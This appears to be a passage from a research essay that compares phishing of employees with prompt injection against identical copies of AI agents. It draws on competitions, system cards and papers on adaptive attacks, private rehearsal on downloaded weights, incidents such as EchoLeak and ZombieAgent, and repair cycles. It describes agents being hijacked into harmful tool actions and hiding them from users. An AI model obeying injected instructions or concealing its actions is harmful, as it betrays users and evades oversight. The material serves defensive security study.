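An organization is much better protected if the attacker needs a large share of its employees to fail at once. Each of the hospital's ten lures fooled less than a third of its recipients, so an attack that required half of them would have failed every time. Collecting victims gradually is easier, though the attacker would have to keep control of the early victims' accounts for months without anyone noticing. The share of hospital employees who had failed at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the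 eighth.

Variety also makes it likely that somebody will notice. The logistics company added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and employees used it on 9.4% of the fake ones. Even the least-reported email drew 832 reports from its 14,733 recipients, or 5.6%. If 100 people receive an email like that and decide independently whether to report it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.3%. About a tenth of all the reports came within five minutes of delivery, and between 30% and 40% within half an hour. One early report may be enough for the security team to remove the message from every mailbox, including those of people who would have clicked. The researchers sent their emails at random times instead of all at once, so these figures only estimate how quickly employees would report a real mass attack.

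The most valuable thing about a varied workforce may be that a few employees can see through a message that fools others and report it. This works even if most employees are careless, as long as reporting is easy. If copies of one model all missed the same injection, none of them would report it.

An attacker who writes to a single employee avoids this alarm, because no colleague sees the message, but then depends on one person's reaction, which is hard to predict. With a typical hospital employee, even the vacation message will fail about two times in three, and the employee may report it.

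## How reliably one injection works on copies of the same model

An injection that has hijacked one copy of a model is much more likely to hijack another copy than a trick that has fooled one employee is to fool a colleague. But the injection often fails on the second copy, even when that copy receives the same text in the same situation. If the second copy has a different task or different safeguards, the injection may have almost no chance of working.

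### Why identical copies can respond differently

A model samples its reply one token at a time, so a chance difference early in the reply can determine whether an agent obeys an injection. Suppose that, after reading a hostile email, a model has a 50% chance of starting its reply by remarking that the email looks suspicious. A copy that does so will probably ignore the attacker's instructions, because the remark is now part of the text it continues from. Another copy with the same weights may start differently and follow the instructions.

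Real copies also rarely have the same sequence. One company's system prompt may forbid its agent to act on instructions in emails, while another's doesn't mention them. Some agents also add notes from earlier sessions to the sequence. The user's request affects what the agent reads and what it looks for. In tests reported by OpenAI, the attack email that worked 50% of the time was about staff records. The user had asked the agent to search the day's emails for information about a new-employee process, so the agent was looking for the kind of message the attacker had sent. The email would probably have worked less often with most other requests. OpenAI doesn't state the number of trials, so the 50% is also only a rough guide.

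Permissions and filters can stop an attack even after the model has followed the injection. OpenAI points out that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. A copy without such a capability may follow the injection and do no harm. ChatGPT also has a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party. The software then either blocks the transfer or shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation. When it asks, the outcome depends on the user's judgment, so identical agents with different users can get different results.

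### A competition with 271,588 attempts

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI models, held a three-week public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or online shopping, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a graphical interface. Each participant could write one piece of content the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

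After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Each attempt was one conversation in which a participant tried a text on one model in one scenario. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios in the final results, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

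The conditions favoured the attackers. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked the models' providers to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

That is reasonable for the attackers' knowledge but not for their skill. The rates are averages over everything participants tried, including first drafts, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A separate Gray Swan benchmark used only very strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt there succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, about nine times the competition's rate.

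### Running a successful attack again

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack on every model that could process it, including the one it had originally worked on. Many attacks failed on that original model, even though the text and scenario were the same. The share that succeeded again on the original model was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT families, and about the same for some much weaker models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

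A rerun rate can be converted into a failure correlation. If p is the share of all attempts that succeed, and r is the share of successful attacks that succeed again, then the probability of two successes is pr. Putting this into the formula for ρ gives

ρ = (r − p) / (1 − p)

An attack that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 once had at least a 50% chance of beating it again (r), compared with 0.5% for an attempt chosen at random (p), so ρ is at least about 0.5. For employees at UC San Diego Health, ρ was 0.08. A lure that had fooled one employee had about a 20% chance of fooling another, compared with 12.6% for a lure chosen at random.

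This contrast exists partly because the competition's attempts included many poor drafts, while the hospital's lures were all finished messages. But that difference barely affects the correlation. If the rerun rate stayed at 50% and p rose to 4.7%, the rate in the stronger benchmark, ρ would still be 0.48.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the reruns repeated an identical situation, whereas the hospital's employees differed in their work, their mood and what they were expecting that day. The correlation of 0.5 therefore applies to copies doing the same job on the same material, and it would be lower for copies doing different jobs. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is also rough, because it comes from rerunning 44 attacks once each. A 50% result from 44 trials has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

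The rerun rate probably understates how often the harm recurred. Among attempts in which Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, only 23.7% also met the criteria for the final reply, such as concealment. Some reruns may therefore have counted as failures even though the model took the harmful action, because it described the action too openly in its reply.

A rerun success rate of 50% could mean that every attack works about half the time, in which case each would hijack roughly half of a fleet in similar surroundings. It could also mean that half the attacks work every time and the rest succeeded once by chance. An attacker who picked one of the reliable attacks could then hijack the whole fleet. Running each attack many times would distinguish these possibilities, but Dziemian and colleagues considered that impractical for so many attacks.

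Some attacks are more than 50% reliable. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, discovered a method called Fake Chain-of-Thought that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. In Gray Swan's competition, human attempts based on a method of the same name succeeded only 4.3% of the time across all the models. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that reliability depends heavily on how well an attacker carries out an idea.

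### One attempt and many attempts

AI developers often report how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts. Anthropic did so in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, using 1,130 attacks from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios. Because the attacks differ, the results don't measure how often the same attack works when repeated, but they do show whether successes are spread evenly. The table compares the results with what we would expect if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from the older benchmark that The Decoder described.

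| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Expected if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | about 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | about 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | about 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | about 99% |

In every row, repeated attempts help the attacker less than they would if the attempts were independent. This is probably because successes cluster, with attacks working repeatedly in some situations and never in others.

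Another test in the Opus 5 system card shows this clustering. Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the agent operated a graphical interface. With extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts, Opus 5 failed in 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%), and all 15 failures occurred in the same scenario.

This test also helps to interpret the rates of 78.6% and 57.1% that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6. They match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, so they probably mean that Shade succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios without additional safeguards and in eight with them. VentureBeat contrasted these rates with 0% for "that same attack" in a coding environment. But in the Opus 5 tests, the coding and graphical scenarios were different, and Shade prepared for each set separately. If Anthropic tested Opus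 4.6 in the same way, the attacks differed as well as the environments, so the contrast is weaker evidence that the environment alone protects a model.

Success rates can also depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own results for three versions of GPT-5.6. Indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, making Luna the most resistant. In Anthropic's results Luna was the least resistant, with injections succeeding within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. Anthropic has an interest in making a competitor's models look weak, but that would not explain why the order reversed. A more likely explanation is that each version is vulnerable to different attacks or scenarios.

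The newest models have improved a little on these numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections.

### The same weights with different safeguards

In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic warns that one injection on a public web page "can compromise any agent that processes it". Its tests of Claude Cowork, whose agents can use a web browser, show how much an attack's success depends on the agent's safeguards. Anthropic prepared 129 browsing environments containing attacks by professional testers and ran ten attempts in each. It tested the models alone and with auto mode, which combines a filter that inspects what the agent reads with another that blocks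 dangerous tool requests. The figures below are for models with extended thinking.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, model alone | Environments broken, model alone | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

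An injection that hijacks Opus 4.8 alone will therefore probably fail against an Opus 4.8 agent with auto mode, even though the weights are identical. Cowork always filters what the agent reads, so no customer runs the model alone, and the difference between real customers is smaller than the difference in the table. Attackers broke none of the 129 environments with auto mode, but the true share of similar environments they could break might still be as high as 2%.

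The table gives another rough measure of reliability. Opus 4.8 failed in about 406 of 1,290 attempts, all in 81 environments with ten attempts each, so attacks in those environments succeeded about 50% of the time. The same rate is 54% for Mythos 5 and 43% for Opus 5. If the ten attempts in each environment used the same attack, these results agree well with Gray Swan's rerun rates. The rate for Sonnet 5 is only 13%, so most of its failures were the only one in ten attempts and may have been bad luck.

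Changing a model's settings can affect an injection's success rate as much as adding a filter. Turning off extended thinking lowered the success rate against Opus 4.8 in the browser from 31.5% to 17.8%, but raised it from 7.03% to 17.44% in Anthropic's coding tests. Two companies running Opus 4.8 could therefore face very different risks if one turned off extended thinking to get faster answers, and which company was safer would depend on what their agents did.

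An injection's success also depends on the version of the safeguards. In Anthropic's earlier tests of its Chrome browser extension, an attacker that combined known techniques succeeded against Opus 4.5 8.0% of the time without these safeguards, 7.6% with the original version and 1.4% with an improved one. During a gradual update, some customers would temporarily have the old safeguards while others had the new ones.

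### Twenty-two teams on one model

If developers can protect copies of a model by giving them different instructions, a fleet might gain some variety without changing its weights. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* offers some evidence from a contest between 22 teams, which Lambda, a cloud-computing company, ran with a research centre at UC Berkeley. Each team built an attacking agent and a defending agent, all using the same open model, gpt-oss-20b. The attackers could see the full history of a battle and adapt after every round, while the defenders remembered nothing between rounds. The final phase had 17,585 battles in 21 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

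Lambda analysed 1,433 winning attacks and found that 46% of them used four kinds of argument, which together worked in 14 of the 21 scenarios. One of these, a false claim that someone had already approved the request, worked on both an agent that approved expenses and one that reordered industrial supplies. The teams had written different defences for different jobs, but the underlying model was still vulnerable to the same claim. The other winning attacks were less general, and six of the ten groups that Lambda identified were each concentrated in a single scenario.

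The rankings show the same pattern. One team's attacker identified which scenario it was in, then used an attack built for that scenario. The team fell at least 13 places when the contest moved to unfamiliar scenarios. Another team, whose attacker chose from a list of general methods, climbed at least 13 places. Differences between deployments can therefore defeat an attack built for one of them, but they protect less against an attacker who expects those differences.

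About 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed. Lambda concludes that a single word can decide whether a defender resists an attack. Lambda may be right, but some of these versions may have failed by chance or because they faced a different team's defender. Gray Swan's reruns showed that an attack that worked once can fail the second time with the same wording. To isolate the effect of the word, Lambda would have to run both versions many times against the same defender.

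Lambda's account is mostly about the attacks and doesn't give each defender's failure rate. The contest shows that many weaknesses were common to different instructions, but without those rates, it doesn't show how much the best instructions reduced them.

### Weakness in the model and weakness in the product

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and documents. An attack called EchoLeak, disclosed in June 2025, needed only one email to a Copilot user. When the user later asked an unrelated question, Copilot's search software added the email to the model's input. The model followed the instructions hidden in the email and leaked confidential data without the user clicking on anything.

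EchoLeak needed a weakness in the model and another in the software. The model followed instructions in an email as if they had come from the user. The software placed a stranger's email next to confidential data and left a way for that data to get out. Microsoft could have stopped the attack by fixing either weakness. The attack on the coding assistant GitLab Duo also exploited both kinds.

These weaknesses affect different groups of customers. A flaw in Copilot's search software would expose Copilot's customers even if Microsoft replaced the model, although a more resistant model might ignore the email. A weakness in the model would affect every product that uses it, including those from companies with no other connection to Microsoft, but the attacker would need a separate route into each product. A configuration flaw affects only customers with a particular setting, but that may be most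 of them if the unsafe setting is the default.

EchoLeak shows that one email could exploit a design that many organisations presumably shared, but not how many of them would have lost data if the attacker had sent it to all of them. Their employees would have asked different questions, so in some companies Copilot might never have retrieved the email. An attacker could improve the odds by writing an email that matched many likely questions, or by sending several.

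## Testing an attack on one's own copy before using it

Sending several emails raises an attacker's chance of success, but each failed email gives the victim a chance to notice the attack. An attacker with access to the same model can test emails privately on their own copy first. The victim then receives only the version that worked best and has no earlier attempts to learn from.

### The arithmetic of rehearsal

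If each attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time, the average rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition, an attacker gets one success in 200 attempts on average. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. To have a 95% chance, the attacker needs about 600 attempts. These figures assume every attempt is equally likely to work. That assumption is optimistic for an attacker with one particular goal, because nobody succeeded against Opus 4.5 in most of the competition's scenarios.

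A single success may be luck, so the attacker has to run the same text repeatedly. A text with a true success rate of 95% would succeed 59 times in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and a less reliable text would do so even less often. If a text succeeds in all 59 trials, the attacker can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 95%. Poor texts usually fail much sooner. One that works half the time has only about a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

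The 95% confidence applies to a text chosen before the trials begin. If the attacker ran 59 trials on each of 100 texts with a true success rate of exactly 95%, about five texts would pass by chance. An attacker who picks a winner from many candidates needs fresh trials to estimate its success rate.

Rehearsal helps only if some messages work better than others. If every message has the same 2% chance of compromising a target, testing can't find a better one. But suppose again that 4% of injections each hijack half of 1,000 copies, and the rest hijack none. An untested injection hijacks 20 copies on average, while one that has worked in private hijacks about 500. The attacker needs only one copy to find such an injection, and its higher chance of success applies to all 1,000 copies as long as their surroundings are similar. The same variation between messages also makes copies fail together.

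An attacker gains less from testing attacks in advance against employees than against copies of an AI agent. At UC San Diego Health, a phisher who used the best of the ten lures instead of a random one would have raised the success rate from 12.6% to 30.8%, or about 2.4 times. Against Opus 4.5, an injection that had worked once succeeded at least 50% of the time when Gray Swan ran it again. That is 100 times the average rate and about ten times the 4.7% success rate in Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks.

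Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the participants as a group were not improving much with practice. But against a few models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, successes came faster for a while after the first 4,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a good method and reused it.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

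Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much attackers gain by adapting to a particular defence. They attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules. Three of the defences changed the prompt, three trained the model to resist attacks, four used a separate filter, and two relied on a test kept secret from the attacker. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could try a text, see the result and revise it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

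The table shows results for two models, alone and with seven of the defences. The fixed attack is a standard text from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents. The adaptive attack is an automated search that makes up to 800 queries per scenario. Its success rate is the share of scenarios in which it found at least one text that worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
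| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

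A company that tested GPT-5 Mini only with the fixed attack would have concluded that the model was immune, with or without a defence. The search was also quick. Across the four models, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence.

These rates don't show how reliable the successful texts were. A scenario counted as broken after one success, and Gray Swan's reruns suggest that many such texts would fail if tried again. The search also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. When attacking a filter, for example, it had access to the filter's estimate of how likely the text was to be an injection.

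Human attackers needed less information. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know the model's name or whether a defence was active. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. That result pools many people's attempts against a single search, but the best individual who tried all 29 also did slightly better than the search, at 75%.

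Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted content. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so testing the attack on one's own copy first would have achieved nothing. These defences suit fewer tasks, because an agent often has to read untrusted content before it can decide what to do.

### Results since then

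Other researchers have also found that fixed attacks make defences look stronger than they are, though by varying amounts. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On another small model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

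*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less information than Nasr and colleagues did. The attacker did not know which defence was active or what the user had asked for, and saw only whether an injection worked. Each text had to work for several user requests, and the attacker ranked texts by how many requests they succeeded on. Ma and colleagues chose this score partly because a single success might be luck. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. That rate is well below those in the table, as expected with a less informed attacker, although the models and attacks also differed.

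Some searches for a working attack find nothing. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), an automated attacker with five queries per case and a budget of $25 never succeeded against leading models. Five queries are too few to show much, given the medians of 13 to 110 in Nasr and colleagues' tests. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking model that got past leading defences on a range of benchmarks. But when *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injection, tried PISmith's published code, the code never found a first success to build on in most tests. The paper warns that a failed search is not evidence that a model is robust.

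Defences outside the model have done better so far. Ma and colleagues tested one called Progent, which restricts the agent's actions, and their adaptive attacker made almost no headway against it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but ordinary code that checked replies for secrets before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that nobody yet knows whether defences that control actions would survive a strong attacker who knew their rules.

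### Better attackers and longer rehearsals

The most recent evidence is from a Google DeepMind paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), in which 16 cooperating AI agents had up to 320 tries to attack a target model in each of 100 scenarios. When the attacking agents ran Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a target that also ran Argon resisted in 66 scenarios, and the six other target models resisted in between one and ten.

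These results probably overstate the danger from harmful injections. An attack counted as successful if the target used a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request, and the action was usually harmless. A model might refuse a harmful version of the same instruction. Google also switched off the filters that normally surround its Gemini models.

The number of tries and the attacker's ability both made a large difference. Argon had lost in 13 of the 100 scenarios after 150 tries, and in 34 by the end. When weaker Gemini models ran the attacking agents, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries. A developer who had tested Argon only against those attackers might have thought the problem was solved. OpenAI's work on *GPT-Red* (2026) shows that developers can also use strong automated attackers to find and fix weaknesses before release.

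Experience in one scenario also helped in others. In one test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon's attacking agents started with no record of past successes, and the target withstood 150 tries in 35% of scenarios. When the agents could add each successful method to a shared record and use it in later scenarios, that figure fell to 5%. An attacker with a private copy can build the same kind of experience before choosing a victim.

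### What the attacker still has to guess

The value of a rehearsal depends on how closely the attacker's copy matches the victim's. The table compares four kinds of access. It separates products with hidden instructions, tools and filters by whether outsiders can use them.

| Access | What the attacker can test | What the attacker must guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloadable weights | The exact model, unseen and without limit | The victim's version, instructions, tools, filters and data |
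| Paid access to a model | The model as the provider runs it, while the provider may be watching | The same, and whether the provider has changed the model |
| An account on a finished product | The model with its hidden instructions and filters | The victim's settings, data and request |
| None, as with a company's internal agent | Only a substitute | Almost everything, including which model it uses |

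For now, the main advantage of downloading a model's weights is that no provider can watch, limit or end an attacker's tests. Having the weights may not lead to better attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a method that used a model's weights to calculate promising changes to a text with one that only read the model's replies. On Qwen3-4B, the first succeeded 24.1% of the time and the second 45.2%. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to the first method's instability when computing power is limited, so a better way of using the weights might reverse the result.

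If the attacker pays for access, the provider can look for signs of an attack and close the account. The amount of traffic may not help much. At the medians that Nasr and colleagues found, an attacker would need between 13 and 110 queries to find a working text and 59 more to confirm that it was reliable, and a busy programmer could easily send that many in a day. The provider might recognise the attack from the content of the queries, since the attacker has to submit the injection itself, but developers testing their own agents submit similar texts for legitimate reasons.

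Malware writers also want to test their programs against antivirus software without alerting the companies that make it. AVCheck, a website that police have since shut down, let them test malware against many antivirus products "without raising alarms", according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, wrote in *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* that criminals disguised their malware, checked that it went undetected and only then deployed it. The Record quoted Dutch police as calling services of this kind an "essential step in deploying malware". Police could seize AVCheck because it was a website, but they can't seize a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

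Hidden filters can make a test on one's own copy misleading. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. An additional Amazon filter screened the text on that route, and they think it probably lowered their success rate. An attacker who tested through another route might have overestimated the success rate on this one. The 59 trials have the same limitation. If a filter blocks the text completely on 60% of victims' agents, a 95% success rate on the attacker's copy becomes 38% across all victims.

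An attacker who can open an account on the product doesn't need to know what its hidden parts are, because each trial tests them all together. Ma and colleagues' attacker adapted to the defence without ever identifying it. A product can make this harder by revealing less about each trial. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker and hid the target's reasoning, Argon's resistance within 150 tries rose from 92% to 100%, and that of 3.8 Flash rose from 61% to 73%. Some attacks on 3.8 Flash still succeeded, but hiding the reasoning helped, as OpenAI expects it to in its own products.

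Not knowing what the user will ask the agent to do is a limited obstacle for an attacker. Hofer and colleagues developed some injections against a set of sample tasks, without knowing which task the user would set. These worked at least as well as injections written for one known task, and they also worked on tasks outside the sample. The request still affects the risk, however. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users told the agent to do whatever a document said than when they named the action themselves.

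An attacker who can't get an account, as with a company's internal agent, has to either rehearse on a substitute or practise on the real target. Hofer and colleagues' injections did not carry over from small open models to GPT-5, so rehearsing on a poor substitute can be useless. Practising on the real target gives accurate results, but every failed trial leaves a message that the company might find.

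### When the model changes

A provider can change a model, its filters or its instructions without telling customers, so a text that works one day may fail the next. Gray Swan collected attacks that had succeeded against various models. They worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. If a text perfected on the older model lost the same proportion of its success, the update would protect about two thirds of the agents that the text could have hijacked.

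The attacker can test attacks again on the new version. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker needed more tries against newer versions of Gemini Flash, but it still broke most of the 100 scenarios. Within 150 tries, it broke 97 against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 69 against 3.7 Flash and 66 against 3.8 Flash. Within 320 tries, it broke 99, 94 and 90.

An unannounced update most disrupts attacks that have to wait for an agent to read them. An attacker who sends an email can test the text again a few minutes beforehand, but one who plants it on a web page doesn't know when an agent will read it or which version that agent will be running. Updates give less protection to companies that download a model and run it themselves, because their copies stay the same until they choose to replace them.

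### How con artists practise

Con artists rehearse too, but mostly on other victims. The caller who targeted fast-food restaurants had ten years to refine his script. He could learn from each call which claims managers believed, but not whether the next manager would obey. A phisher who had tried the hospital's vacation message on thousands of its staff would know its success rate accurately, but would still expect most similar employees to ignore it.

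An attacker can run the same test 59 times on a private copy of an agent, because each new run normally starts without any record of the earlier ones. Trials on one employee wouldn't be repeats of the same test, because the employee would remember the earlier attempts. An agent that keeps notes between sessions might remember a suspicious email, but the attacker can erase the copy's notes and start again.

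Attackers can sometimes probe an organisation more than once. In IT World Canada, Kevin Mitnick, a security consultant who had been to prison for stealing source code, described how hackers probe a help desk. They call and pretend to be an employee who has lost a password, find out what proof of identity the desk asks for, make an excuse to hang up, and go to find the answers. This works because the desk will follow the same procedure on the next call, even if someone else answers.

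A failed attempt may put people on guard, but the effect on individuals seems weak. A review of Mitnick's book in CSO (2002) recommended repeated mock attacks as the best way to teach employees to resist. The hospital's exercises offer little support for this, since training employees each time they failed barely helped.

Organisations learn faster than their employees, because one person's report can protect everyone else. If a phisher tried 200 drafts on different employees at the logistics company, at least one person would almost certainly report it, even at the lowest reporting rate seen there. An attacker who tried the same drafts on downloaded weights would alert no one.

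## Repairing and limiting a weakness that all copies share

Developers can privately attack the same weights that attackers target, as often as they like. When they find a weakness, they can train a new version and send it to every customer. No employer can do this with staff. UC San Diego Health had to train its employees one by one, and the training barely helped. The ability to repair every copy is the best reply to the claim that copies are more exposed than a workforce, because it makes their sameness an advantage. How much this helps depends on how fast a repair reaches the copies and how much of the weakness it removes.

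### From discovery to release

OpenAI described its repair cycle for the Atlas browser agent in December 2025. The cycle begins with the automated attacker, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success so that it repeats what worked. Reinforcement learning suits attacks such as a fraudulent bank transfer, which take many steps and can be judged a success or failure only at the end. Some of the attacks the attacker found took hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that were new to OpenAI's human testers and absent from outside reports.

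When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent's model against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. Its staff also check the records of those attacks for faults outside the model, and may change the monitoring, the safety instructions or the surrounding software. OpenAI can also imitate criminals' techniques and put them through the same cycle. In December it gave no figures for how long a cycle takes or how much the retrained model had improved.

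*GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model of the same name against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task, so GPT-Red had to keep finding new attacks as they improved. By the end it could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks, which had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

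Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections, but it had trained against GPT-Red, so this figure mostly measures resistance to a familiar attacker. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* noted that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeeded. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges or are hidden in images, which OpenAI leaves to human testers.

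*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar cycle for Google's office software. Google collects attacks from its own testers, paid outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, discard duplicates and classify the rest by technique and effect. They then generate variants, using some to retrain the defences and keeping others for testing. They measure an improvement by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail with and without it. Google can also change central settings, for example to block a particular pattern of text, and these changes take effect sooner than a retrained model.

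### How long copies wait for a repair

Two ChatGPT flaws found by the security company Radware took weeks or months to repair. ShadowLeak allowed an email to make ChatGPT's research agent leak data from a user's Gmail inbox. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) says OpenAI learned of it on 18 June 2025 and fixed it in early August, about seven weeks later. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Radware told OpenAI about a related flaw, ZombieAgent, in September 2025. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates the repair to 16 December, 11 to 15 weeks later. Both attacks also relied on the software around the model, so these dates don't show how long retraining takes.

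The harm during such a delay depends on how the injection reaches agents. Suppose an attacker plants one on a web page, and each of a company's agents has an independent 2% chance of visiting the page each day. About 63% of the agents will have read it after seven weeks, and about 84% after 13 weeks. If the attacker instead emails every agent at once, even a one-day repair may come too late.

A retrained model protects only the customers who run it. OpenAI gave the new Atlas model to all Atlas users, but a company that builds its own product on a model may stay with an old version because a new one could behave differently. A product still running GPT-5.1 would remain open to Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks that GPT-5.6 largely resists. Attackers can also learn from OpenAI's announcement of the improvement which technique to try on such products.

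### Repairs that miss the technique

According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, OpenAI had already blocked one way of smuggling data out through web addresses, but ZombieAgent used another. Retraining can similarly leave a model vulnerable to other techniques if the attacks in the training set differ in wording but share a technique.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks produces a better defence. The researchers ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one version of Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked both versions with three methods that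 were not used in training. One method used fixed texts, and the other two revised their texts over about 250 attempts per task.

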